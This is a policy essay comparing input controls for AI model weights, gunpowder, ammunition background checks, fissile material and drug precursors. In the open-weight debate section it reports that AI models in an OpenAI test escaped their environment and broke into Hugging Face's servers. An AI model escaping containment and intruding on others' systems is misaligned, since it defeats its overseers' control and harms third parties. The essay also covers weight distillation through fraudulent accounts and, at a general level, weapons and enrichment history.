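In June 2026 the US government took two leading AI models off the market without restricting any chips. An October Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned 19 days later, on 1 July. The analysis treats such interventions as licensing in practice, although the president's June executive order on AI disclaims any licensing requirement.

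The State Department had also used export rules against Wilson in 2013. It acted within two days, but by then there were 100,000 copies. Anthropic's customers had received only the model's answers and not its weights, so they had nothing to run when the company stopped serving them. The law would also have been less helpful if Anthropic had published the weights. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) points out that the Commerce Department's export rules generally do not apply to freely available software.

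This kind of control works only on companies that the government can give orders to, and only while the weights stay secret. Theft would end that control as completely as a deliberate release, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects such theft to get easier. Still, a few companies guarding a few files are far easier to control than a gun file on the open internet. For unreleased weights, premise 1 is false at present, or at least much weaker than the usual argument for chip controls assumes.

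### Papers, staff and distillation

Securing a model's weights protects only part of what a competitor could use. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), object to calling a model simply "open" or "closed", because an AI system has many parts, including its data, source code, weights and the people who build it, and each can be more or less open. A company can guard its weights while its researchers publish papers or take years of know-how to a rival. Unpublished methods spread more slowly than published ones, which is why some treaty proposals would restrict AI research while others would have everyone publish it.

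Distillation leaks a model's abilities without leaking its algorithms or weights. Any developer that sells a model's answers is also selling data that could train another model. According to Stout, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an honest customer could easily reach, so each account could have looked normal.

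The accusation became a diplomatic matter in July 2026, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, had built its new model Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. He also said that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. The public evidence is weaker than his claims. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) says that many people strongly suspect large-scale distillation, but that no evidence shows K3 was trained on Mythos, another of Anthropic's leading models.

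Stout thinks the seller is the right party to stop distillation, since only the seller can see how accounts are created and paid for, and what patterns their questions follow. Legal remedies are less useful. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) considers copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition and contract, and finds that none fits well. Contract is usually the best option, but terms of service do not bind people who never agreed to them.

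So developers can partly control distillation, unlike the spread of a published paper. They can close suspicious accounts, limit each customer's queries, or refuse to sell access to their best model. The first two measures still allow some leakage. Refusing to sell works best but costs the most, because the developer gives up the income that paid for the model.

### Weights that a developer publishes

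Moonshot released K3 as an open-weight model on 16 July 2026. Premise 1 is about as strong for a model released this way as it is for the Liberator. The developer can't recall the file and, as Mishcon de Reya points out, can't limit how fast somebody else's hardware runs the model.

Legal tools aimed at the publisher do not change this. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested putting distillers on the Entity List, which names organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. SiliconANGLE relays a report that listing Chinese labs would in effect have barred US companies from using their models without a licence. Stout argues, more convincingly, that a listing restricts what Americans may send to a lab but does not stop them downloading what the lab has already published. He adds that a ban under US emergency economic powers would conflict with an exemption for informational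 materials, which courts relied on in 2020 when they blocked parts of the restrictions on TikTok.

A government's best opportunity is therefore before release. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill's safety duties would have continued after a model's release, and Nobel and colleagues think those duties would have been impossible for open-weight developers, who cannot patch or monitor copies that other people hold. A rule that requires testing before release avoids that problem, but it binds only developers within the government's reach, so a US rule would not bind Moonshot, which is in Beijing.

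This also limits what a government gains by controlling the weights that other developers keep secret. Nobel and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. K3 seems to have been somewhat further behind, since Stout quotes a judgement that it was "pretty much on par" with the best public models of early 2026. If the gap stays that size, keeping weights secret delays the spread of a given ability by months. The gap might widen if closed developers published less and prevented more distillation, because published research and distillation both help open models catch up.

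### The dispute over open-weight models

K3 started a debate over whether governments should restrict models like it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, called open weights "inherently decelerationist", arguing that free copies discourage companies from paying for the next advance. Bessent treated the matter as theft of American intellectual property.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a statement denying that the company had ever sought a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but asked for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently powerful model, open or closed. On the other side, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla and others signed an open letter opposing further restrictions on open-weight models, arguing that such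 models support innovation, competition and customers' control over their own systems. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones.

The main argument for restriction is that an attacker needs only one weakness to break into a computer, while a defender has to cover them all. If a model can find such weaknesses by itself, publishing it gives everyone that ability, and the publisher can't take it back. Mishcon de Reya finds this argument sound in principle but doubts that the public evidence shows current models are dangerous enough to justify restriction. Citing work by the UK's AI Security Institute, it suggests that the risk depends on how close a model's dangerous abilities are to the frontier, not only on whether its weights are open.

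Opponents reply that defenders need these models too. Stout argues that nobody will protect billions of devices with a $200-a-month subscription, whereas a free model can look for fraudulent emails on each one. Some lawyers and security testers cannot send their data to an outside company, and commercial models often refuse security work that the client has authorised. That July, during an internal test at OpenAI, closed models with their usual refusals reduced escaped from the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem. The incident gives both sides some support. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the break-in, but the models' abilities show why somebody might hesitate to give such models to everyone.

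Amodei's proposal to require testing based on a model's abilities seems easier to defend than a ban on open models, because it applies to the OpenAI models as well as to K3. Mishcon de Reya also prefers this approach, but warns that AI companies should not set the thresholds by themselves and that a large company can afford tests more easily than a small open-source team.

Stout and Mishcon de Reya both accept premise 1 for published weights but draw opposite conclusions. Mishcon de Reya argues that regulating access to computing power is the only realistic option left, because chips are finite and traceable. Stout thinks chip controls are at best a delay, and would have companies police their APIs instead. Policing APIs can slow distillation and catch customers who misuse a closed model, but it cannot stop misuse of K3, which anyone with enough chips can run without an API. Stout accepts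 this limit and would rather give defenders the same models.

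## Whether gunpowder could be controlled

Premise 1 holds about as strongly for gun files as a supporter of input controls could wish. Whether powder or ammunition is the right input to control depends on the other four premises. People disagree about the first of these, premise 2, which concerns how hard the input is to make.

Neil Gershenfeld, who directs the Center for Bits and Atoms at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks ammunition is harder to make than a gun. In a 2018 interview, NHPR's *Panic Over 3D-Printed Guns 'Misdirected,' Scholar Says*, he called making a gun "an easy hardware store project". He said ammunition is "really poorly controlled" and that regulating it would be the obvious thing to do "in a coherent world". But he also said that some people will always get guns and that no rule can prevent it.

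Route Fifty's *Can Ammo Control Curb 3D-Guns?* makes a similar case and quotes the engineer John Carnes, who pointed out that a 3D printer cannot turn plastic or metal into gunpowder. But people made gunpowder for centuries without printers, and Lipson conceded that they can make it at home.

Gershenfeld and Lipson disagree less than they seem to, because Gershenfeld was talking about ammunition and Lipson about powder. Modern cartridges are made precisely in factories, and a bad one can jam the gun or injure the shooter. Crude powder is much easier to get. Premise 2 therefore holds fairly well for someone who wants a gun that fires reliably many times, but poorly for someone who needs only one or two shots.

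### Federal law on powder

US federal law normally requires anyone buying explosives to have a licence or permit, which involves a background check. The same statute exempts small-arms ammunition and its components, including smokeless powder, the propellant in modern cartridges. It also exempts up to 50 pounds of commercially made black powder, an older propellant, for sporting, recreational or cultural use in antique firearms. A handgun cartridge contains well under a gram of powder, so 50 pounds is a generous allowance.

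A separate statute, the Gun Control Act of 1968, counts propellant powder as ammunition. People with felony convictions and several other groups may not possess it, and dealers may not knowingly sell it to them. But federal law does not require dealers to check buyers' records, so a shop that sells powder to a stranger with a felony conviction has usually done nothing illegal.

The 1968 act originally also required ammunition dealers to hold a licence and record their buyers, which is close to one of the schemes Lipson might have had in mind. Congress dropped most of these requirements in 1986, with the support of the federal firearms bureau, which thought the records had little value to the police. In April 2013, two months after Lipson's interview and just after the Boston Marathon bombing, Senator Frank Lautenberg proposed background checks for buyers of black and smokeless powder, but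 Congress did not pass his bill.

Premise 3, that somebody can control the supply, is more plausible than this history suggests. Only a handful of American plants make smokeless powder, and a government could count what they ship and what comes in through the ports. It could probably cut everybody's supply in half, but it would find it much harder to withhold powder from a few thousand dangerous people while millions of others go on buying it in shops and by post. A government could enforce a ban or a quota at the factories, but it would have to rely on shops to enforce a rule about who may buy.

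### Markers in powder

Congress also paid for a study of a milder approach, which was to leave powder on sale but put additives in it to help detect or trace homemade bombs. *Black and Smokeless Powders*, the National Research Council's 1998 report, considered two kinds of additive. A *detection marker* would help a machine or a dog find the powder before a bomb went off. An *identification taggant*, a coded particle that would survive the explosion, would let investigators trace the powder to a batch, and then through sales records to a list of buyers.

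The committee recommended against requiring either markers for detecting gunpowder or taggants for tracing it at the time, though it wanted more research and left the question open in case bombings became more frequent or severe. X-ray machines could already find many gunpowder bombs. Taggants would have required a chain of records from the factory to the last buyer, which is roughly what Congress had abolished in 1986. A bomber could also avoid taggants by using old powder, which keeps for decades.

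The case is even weaker for shootings, since the police often already have a bullet or cartridge case to work from. A detection marker is closer to what Lipson and Kurman hoped for when they wrote about chemical sensors. But if every can of powder contained one, a sensor at a railway station would react to a police officer's pistol and perhaps to the jacket of someone who had been at a shooting range that morning. US law requires detection markers in plastic explosives, but few civilians buy those, so an alarm is much stronger evidence of a threat.

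### How little ammunition a crime takes

The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the industry's trade association, estimated that manufacturers produced 8.1 billion rounds for the US market in 2018. On the other side, *The need for protection*, a study of exposure to gun violence, gives a figure of more than 171,000 firearm-related visits to emergency rooms in 2022. Suppose that each of those visits followed the firing of ten rounds, which seems generous, since many were accidents or suicide attempts. Then

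171,000 × 10 = 1.71 million rounds,

or about 0.02 per cent of a year's production. The figure leaves out people who died before they reached a hospital and shots that hit nobody. Multiplying it by ten to allow for them still gives only 0.2 per cent.

Premise 4 fails here. Even if a law eliminated 99 per cent of new ammunition, the remaining 81 million rounds would be 47 times the 1.71 million in the estimate. The law would ruin target shooting long before it made rounds scarce for murderers, unless it also controlled very effectively who got the remaining one per cent.

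Nobody counts the ammunition that American civilians already own, but a rough estimate is possible. They own between 300 and 400 million guns, according to *Clinical strategies for reducing firearm suicide*. If they had one box of 50 rounds per gun, they would have 15 to 20 billion rounds, or about two years' production.

That may well be too low. According to the California Department of Justice's *APPS Annual Report 2025*, state agents seized 1,437 guns, counting unfinished ones, and 366,482 rounds in 2025 from people who had lost the right to own guns. One man in San Bernardino County had about 65,435 of those rounds, enough for more than 6,500 shootings at ten rounds each. Without him and his 22 guns, the average was 213 rounds per gun. At that rate, the whole country would have between 64 and 85 billion rounds, or eight to ten years' production. The people in the report are not typical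 gun owners, so the national figure is closer to a guess than an estimate.

A tax has the same problem. In 1993 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan tried to raise ammunition taxes by 10,000 per cent, according to Route Fifty. If that means a tax of a hundred times the price, a 50-cent round would cost about $50. Somebody planning one murder could still afford a few rounds, while somebody who practises with 500 rounds every weekend would pay about $25,000 each time.

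Capping ammunition to limit the scale of attacks also doesn't help as much as one might hope. In one of the worst mass shootings in American history, a gunman killed 60 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, firing more than 1,000 rounds in about ten minutes. A keen target shooter uses about that many in a few weekends. To stop the gunman, a cap would have to be very low for everyone.

### California's ammunition checks

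Since the quantity bought does not distinguish criminals from hobbyists, the alternative is to check the buyers. California has done this since July 2019 under a 2016 ballot measure. Buyers must go to a licensed vendor in person, and the vendor must get the state's approval before handing over the ammunition. The checks cover loaded cartridges but not loose powder, so the policy is closer to Gershenfeld's idea than to Lipson's.

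Most buyers use a *standard check*, which looks for their name, address, date of birth and identity number in the state's records of gun owners. It originally cost $1. NRA-ILA's *California* (2024), a notice from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, objected when the state proposed raising the fee to $5. The state replied in the California Department of Justice's *Final Statement of Reasons* that $1 did not cover the programme's cost. Buyers who are not in the gun records can use a *basic check*, which cost $19 when the system began.

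In the first seven months, the state rejected 101,047 standard checks because the buyer's details did not match its records. An official from the state's Department of Justice confirmed the number at a 2020 hearing, whose transcript is in *Plaintiffs Appellees Supp EOR Volume 1 of 2* (2024), part of the record of a lawsuit against the checks. The state also denied 770 transactions in those months because the buyer was prohibited from owning ammunition, according to an official's declaration in *Appellants EOR Volume 4 of 4* (2024). Staff reviewed most of these denials and found that 16 of the buyers had been eligible. The judge at the hearing gave a lower figure of 188 prohibited people, perhaps because he was counting people and only one type of check. Even using the figure of 770, the state rejected about 131 checks over mismatched records for every transaction it denied because the buyer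 was prohibited.

*How This California Ammunition Law Fell Over Itself*, an article in the National Rifle Association magazine *America's 1st Freedom*, puts the rejections at about 16 per cent of attempted purchases, which implies some 630,000 attempts in those seven months. Typical reasons were a misspelled middle name, or "Bobby" where the record had "Robert". By 2023 the rate had fallen to 11 per cent, but that was still 322 people a day, according to Benitez (2024), the trial judge in *Rhode v. Bonta*. These figures imply more than a million checks a year.

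The problem seems to have persisted. The California Department of Justice's *AB 1191 and SB 965 Legislative Report 2026* (2026) covers 95 ammunition vendors that the state inspected in 2025. In the year before their inspections, the state denied 10,448 of the 77,193 checks these vendors submitted, or 14 per cent. The report does not break these denials down by reason, and the vendors may not be typical. But at the gun dealers inspected that year, the state denied only 0.7 per cent of firearm checks because the buyer was prohibited. Prohibited people are unlikely to be twenty times as common among ammunition buyers, so most of the ammunition denials were probably mismatches again.

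The checks led shops to refuse ammunition to 191 prohibited people in 2024, Everytown told the Times of San Diego (2025), citing the state. The state reports that 201 prohibited people with guns on record tried to buy ammunition in 2025. The California Department of Justice's *APPS Annual Report 2024* implies that the state knew of about 26,000 such people at the start of 2025. So fewer than one in a hundred of them failed a check when trying to buy ammunition that year.

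One possible explanation for the low number is that the checks deter people who know they would fail, in which case counting denials misses most of the benefit. The state argued in court in 2019 that without checks prohibited people "regularly purchase ammunition from unwitting vendors", as the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. There is decent evidence for this. George Tita and colleagues, in *The Criminal Purchase of Firearm Ammunition* (2006), examined sales records from Los Angeles shops and found that 2.6 per cent of buyers were prohibited. In the first seven months of California's checks, the state denied only about 0.12 per cent of transactions because the buyer was prohibited, so something was keeping most of these buyers out of the shops.

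But the checks may only have sent them elsewhere. They could use ammunition they had at home, ask a friend with a clean record, or drive to Nevada or Arizona, where shops don't run these checks. Bringing ammunition back from another state is generally illegal, but police don't search every car. Guns certainly reach California from other states. Federal agents traced 28 per cent of the crime guns that police recovered there in 2023 to sales in other states. No similar figure exists for ammunition, because rounds have no serial numbers. The state has not been collecting figures on how much ammunition its vendors lose or have stolen either, although it now plans to ask them. This missing data is a problem for premise 3, which assumes that inspectors can count the input.

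There does not seem to be a good estimate of how the checks have affected the number of shootings, and one would be hard to produce. The pandemic began eight months after the checks did, and gun sales rose sharply across the country. California also passed other gun laws during this period. Police there have been recovering fewer untraceable homemade guns since 2021, but the state credits its laws and lawsuits against those guns, not the ammunition checks.

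The checks clearly help in one way. When a purchase is denied, the police learn that somebody who should not have a gun probably has one. In 2025, investigations that began with a denial led to the seizure of 53 guns and 1,553 rounds. The California Department of Justice says that nearly every such investigation results in a seizure of guns or ammunition, but this is hard to reconcile with its own totals. Agents found 18 guns in a single house in Perris, where a woman with a felony conviction had tried to buy ammunition. If the total includes those, the other 223 cases the agents closed produced only 35 guns, so most of them can have yielded ammunition at best. Even so, the agents would have had a harder time finding the 53 guns without the denials.

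### The objection from lawful shooters

The lead plaintiff against the checks is Kim Rhode, an Olympic shooting champion who lives in California. She needs a lot of practice, and the magazine America's 1st Freedom complains that she can't have ammunition posted to her home or bring back what she buys at competitions elsewhere. It also says that more than a third of the people whom the system first rejected had still not bought any ammunition six months later. Some may have lost interest or bought it another way, but others had presumably done nothing wrong and given up.

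For premise 5, the wrongful rejections matter more than the fee. A fee of one or five dollars is small next to the price of the ammunition. Being refused a lawful purchase because of an old address is much more irritating, and it happened to far more people than the law was meant to stop. The problem is fixable in principle, since the fall from 16 to 11 per cent suggests that better records help. A system that wrongly rejected one buyer in a thousand would be much easier to defend.

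The courts have not settled whether the burden is too great. Benitez struck the checks down in January 2024. In July 2025 a federal appeals court panel agreed, two to one, that they violate the constitutional right to bear arms (*Rhode v. Bonta*; Ikuta and Bybee, 2025). Judge Ikuta wrote for the majority. Bybee dissented, saying that the law "on its face, imposes no delay, and a mere one-dollar fee" (quoted in the ABA Journal).

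An order by Chief Judge Murguia (2025) vacated that decision in December 2025 and sent the case to a larger panel of 11 judges, who heard arguments on 25 March 2026. They had not ruled by 1 November, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026), and vendors have continued to run the checks.

Bloomberg Law's *California's Ammo Background Check Law Divides Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the judges concentrated on a footnote in a 2022 Supreme Court ruling. The footnote generally allows licensing schemes with objective conditions, unless officials abuse them through long waits or high fees. The rejection rate therefore matters legally as well as practically, because the 11 per cent did face delay, even though Bybee's "no delay" is true of the law as written. Everytown for Gun Safety (2025) told the court that the checks are clearly constitutional under the Supreme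 Court's recent rulings. The California Rifle & Pistol Association, one of the plaintiffs, argues that the country's founders considered ammunition essential to lawful gun ownership. The association says on its website, CRPA, that twenty-six states and the US Justice Department have filed briefs on its side.

### Halle and Nara

California has checks, but it also has a huge existing supply. Germany and Japan have had strict controls for decades, and an attacker in each country has tried to get around them by making his own weapons.

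In Germany, civilians need official permission to own most guns and to buy ammunition or propellant powder. On 9 October 2019, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur, a far-right extremist, Stephan Balliet, tried to force his way into a synagogue in Halle where about 50 people were praying, but the door held. He shot and killed a woman passing in the street and then a man in a kebab shop. He had built his guns himself, some of them with 3D-printed parts. They jammed repeatedly, and several people he aimed at got away. He had said beforehand that one of his aims was to prove that improvised weapons work, but during his livestream of the attack he complained about how badly his had performed.

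Seven months earlier, a gunman with similar beliefs had killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, using guns he had bought legally. The comparison suggests that Germany's controls saved lives by leaving Balliet with bad equipment. But it is only one case, and much of the difference was due to the door that kept him out of the synagogue.

Japan's controls are stricter than Germany's, and its police recorded only ten shootings in 2021, with one death. On 8 July 2022 Tetsuya Yamagami fired twice at the former prime minister Shinzo Abe at a campaign event in Nara, and the second shot killed Abe. Investigators found that Yamagami had made both the gun and the powder, and police found more homemade guns at his flat.

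Homemade equipment was inadequate for Balliet, who wanted to kill dozens of people and needed a gun that would fire repeatedly. It was adequate for Yamagami because he wanted to kill one man and could get close to him. This is what one would expect if controlling guns and ammunition limits the scale of attacks but can't fully replace controlling designs. News reports can't show how many people gave up on a plan because they couldn't get a gun or ammunition, but Japan's very low number of shootings suggests that some did. Powder rules probably explain only a small part of that low number, because Japan restricts guns just as tightly.

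### Japan's response

After the killing, the Japanese authorities turned to restricting information about how to make weapons. In February 2023 the police widened their monitoring of the internet to include posts about making guns and explosives, so that they could ask websites to remove them. In June 2024 parliament amended the law on firearms and swords, and it is now a crime to publicly incite people to possess guns illegally. This can include posting a video on how to make a gun. The maximum penalty is a year in prison or a fine of 300,000 yen, roughly $2,000.

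The offence requires incitement, so it is narrower than New Jersey's ban on distributing gun files. Someone who posts a technical drawing without encouraging anyone to build the gun may not have committed it. The same amendment introduced controls on coil guns, which fire a projectile with electromagnets and use no powder. Coil guns are so far a poor substitute for conventional guns, but parliament evidently did not want to rely on every future weapon needing powder.

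Controlling powder partly requires controlling a design as well. Powder is an input to shooting, but it is also a product, and the instructions for making it are as easy to copy as a gun file. A government that restricts powder because it cannot contain gun files therefore faces the same problem again with powder. It can try to restrict the ingredients, many of which have ordinary uses, or the instructions. Japan already asked shops to report suspicious purchases of chemicals, but Yamagami still got what he needed.

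It is much less clear that controlling the instructions would have stopped Yamagami. He spent months on the project, and long before parliament acted, the information was in old books and on foreign websites, which a Japanese law can do little about. The new offence might put off a bored teenager who would otherwise have come across an instructional video, and that is a reasonable aim for a law with a $2,000 fine, but someone as persistent as Yamagami would have just had to search longer.

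## Fissile material and drug chemicals as tests of input control

A patient person can make a little gunpowder at home, and one murder takes very little of it. Nuclear weapons are nearly the opposite. Information about their design has been getting out since the 1940s, but a bomb also needs several kilograms of *fissile material*, in practice plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes a factory to make. Controls on the chemicals used to make illegal drugs have had more mixed results. The best-known study of them found a very large effect that mostly disappeared within 18 months.

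### Designing a bomb from public sources

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. A third joined the next year. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, recounts that supervisors communicated with the team only in writing so that their facial expressions wouldn't give anything away. By December 1966, after about three person-years of work, the team had finished designing a plutonium bomb. Laboratory staff told them it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

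James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done this, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had the laboratory's computers for calculations, and nobody ever built their bomb. Still, a government needs only one such team and could find three good physicists without much difficulty.

The courts tested nuclear secrecy in 1979. In March a federal judge in Wisconsin barred *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked it out from public material and interviews. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter from another amateur with much the same information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine published the article in November. An explanation of the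 principle is still not a working design, and the Livermore team had seen no way to design a hydrogen bomb they could trust without testing one.

So premise 1, that nobody can contain the design, is roughly true of a simple atomic bomb and less true of advanced ones. The US government has never accepted it even for the simple kind. Nearly 60 years after the experiment, officials still black out most of the Livermore report, including the list of public sources the team read. Fissile material is the best precedent for controlling an input, and governments still guard the design as well.

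### Why the material is hard to make

In *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) points out that designing a bomb on paper is far easier than producing the material for it. The Livermore team's design took three young physicists working part-time. The team estimated that a reactor and processing plants able to make 50 kilograms of plutonium would cost $60 million, or about $600 million in today's money, and that running them would take several hundred staff and another $10 million a year.

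Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A state has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from dangerously radioactive fuel in a heavily shielded plant. Uranium can be mined, but only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs. The rest is chemically almost identical and only slightly heavier, so *enrichment*, which raises the share of uranium-235, means repeating a tiny separation many times. In the 1940s this took American engineers nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit used, according to the nuclear engineer Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025).

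Raw uranium is not the scarce input. Libya bought 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981. It had still not enriched any uranium when it gave up its weapons programme in 2003, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008).

### Counting in significant quantities

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states with civilian nuclear programmes do not divert material to weapons. Its unit is the *significant quantity*, which it defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). For uranium below 20 per cent, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because the material would need more enrichment first.

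Each plant keeps accounts of the nuclear material that comes in, goes out and remains, and inspectors compare these accounts with their own measurements, seals and cameras. They try to visit often enough to notice the loss of a significant quantity before anyone could turn it into bomb parts. For highly enriched uranium, they aim to detect a loss within a month. In 2024, IAEA inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. Some proposed AI treaties would copy this system for chips, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

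The IAEA's figures are partly political. In *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”* (2025), Moore warns against reading them as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted 4 kilograms, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded. But if 4 kilograms is closer to what a bomb requires, a state could divert enough plutonium for one while staying below the amount that inspections are designed to detect.

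Iran shows both how precise the counting can be and how suddenly it can stop. The agency estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, and its inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of that, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). At 60 per cent, this comes to

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities.

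Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, the United States joined in later, and the inspectors left. By the end of July the agency was reminding Iran that a check on the highly enriched uranium was overdue (IAEA, 2026), and it has still not carried one out. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that the stock remained unaccounted for, although the strikes had destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running. Iran had also declared a fourth plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing began. The agency does not know exactly where it is, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

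Inspectors can count material only where a government lets them in. They can give warning, but they cannot stop a government that has decided to go ahead. In premise 3's terms, they watch supply well in most of the world but hardly at all in the country that worries other governments most.

### States that made their own, and the Khan network

Gas centrifuges, the usual way to separate uranium today, spin very fast to sort its two forms by weight. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked on centrifuges in the Netherlands in the 1970s and took designs home. His first Pakistani model was based on one from Urenco, the European enrichment company, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*. By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. When it then moved to a better centrifuge, Khan was left with spare parts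 for the old one and began selling them abroad through many of the channels he had used to import them, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2005) chronology.

The case of Libya, one of his customers, helps show what money and designs can buy. Libya first paid for centrifuge information around 1990 and decided it was not worth the price. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. It later ordered 10,000 of a newer type, and Khan's network arranged for suppliers in 13 countries to make and ship the equipment. The network also supplied documents on how to design and build a weapon. Yet Libya never completed a working set of linked centrifuges, and the IAEA concluded that it lacked the ability to design or make weapon components.

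Much of the network's information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form, which worried the agency most. People can copy the instructions for making fissile material, just as they can for gunpowder. But Yamagami needed only months to get from instructions to powder, whereas Pakistan took about ten years to produce fissile material and Libya had not managed it after two decades.

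Kemp thinks that even this obstacle has mostly gone. He told MIT News in *3 Questions* that he and his colleagues had studied 21 centrifuge programmes, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, and concluded that technology stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and equipment. He estimates that a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million in 2014. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge without foreign help.

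If so, input control may be getting too much credit for the small number of nuclear powers. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there could be 15 or 20 by the 1970s, and there are nine today. Supporters of safeguards can count that difference as a success. Kemp argues instead that most states able to build a bomb chose not to, because they valued their ties with other countries more or felt no serious threat. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges but did not go on to build bombs. Kemp sees the remaining technical obstacle as organisational, since a state has to be able to run a research programme, which Libya could not do.

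Kemp is persuasive about capable states that badly want a bomb. However, his $20 million estimate is for a team that already has the expertise, and a state still has to assemble that team, hide it and keep it going for years. That leaves time for diplomacy, sanctions or, as in Iran, air strikes. Controlling fissile material therefore seems to delay states for a long time, while against terrorists it has so far been almost a full substitute for controlling designs. No terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear weapon, although the designs have been good enough since the 1960s. Selden, one of the Livermore physicists, thought a group with real skill and ample resources could build one. Few groups have both, and one that did would probably still have to steal the material.

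### The methamphetamine shock of 1995

People have shared methamphetamine recipes for decades, and governments have concentrated on controlling *precursors*, the chemicals that become part of the drug. In the 1990s the main precursors were also ingredients in cold medicines. In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two companies that had been supplying more than half the precursors for the country's methamphetamine.

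Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, treated this as a natural experiment. A drug's price and its harms usually affect each other, and both change with fashion, so it is hard to tell what a policy did. Here the supply fell abruptly for a reason unrelated to demand. Dobkin and Nicosia tracked the drug's price and purity in California, and then hospital admissions, drug treatment, arrests and crime.

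| Measure | Change after the shutdown | Return to about the earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Within 18 months |

Drug use among arrestees also fell, by 55 per cent. These are very large effects for a drug policy. Hospital admissions took much longer to recover than the drug's price did, so somebody who looked only at the price would have missed most of the effects. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. This contradicts the reporter Steve Suo, quoted by Correctional News in *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, who wrote that crime and addiction both fell each time the price rose. Dobkin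 and Nicosia's evidence is better, although the later study *Precursor to crime* points out that it comes from California alone.

The shutdown delayed harm without ending it, but eighteen months with fewer people in hospital was worthwhile, especially since it took closing only two companies. The delay would have been more valuable if the state had used it to get users into treatment, but treatment admissions also fell.

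### What producers did next

The producers found other suppliers and then other methods. Production for the US market moved increasingly to large organisations in Mexico, which bought their chemicals from further away. One supply chain from China delivered over 5 million kilograms of chemicals to Mexican trafficking groups in less than four years, according to the Service to America Medals page on the prosecutors who broke it up, *Kaitlin Sahni, Kate Naseef, Nhan Nguyen and the Chemical Prosecutions Team*. The methamphetamine samples that DEA chemists profiled in 2023 averaged 95.5 per cent purity, according to the DEA's *CY 2023 Annual Methamphetamine Report* (2025). The drug seems to be at least as pure now as it was before the 1995 shutdown, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of samples differ.

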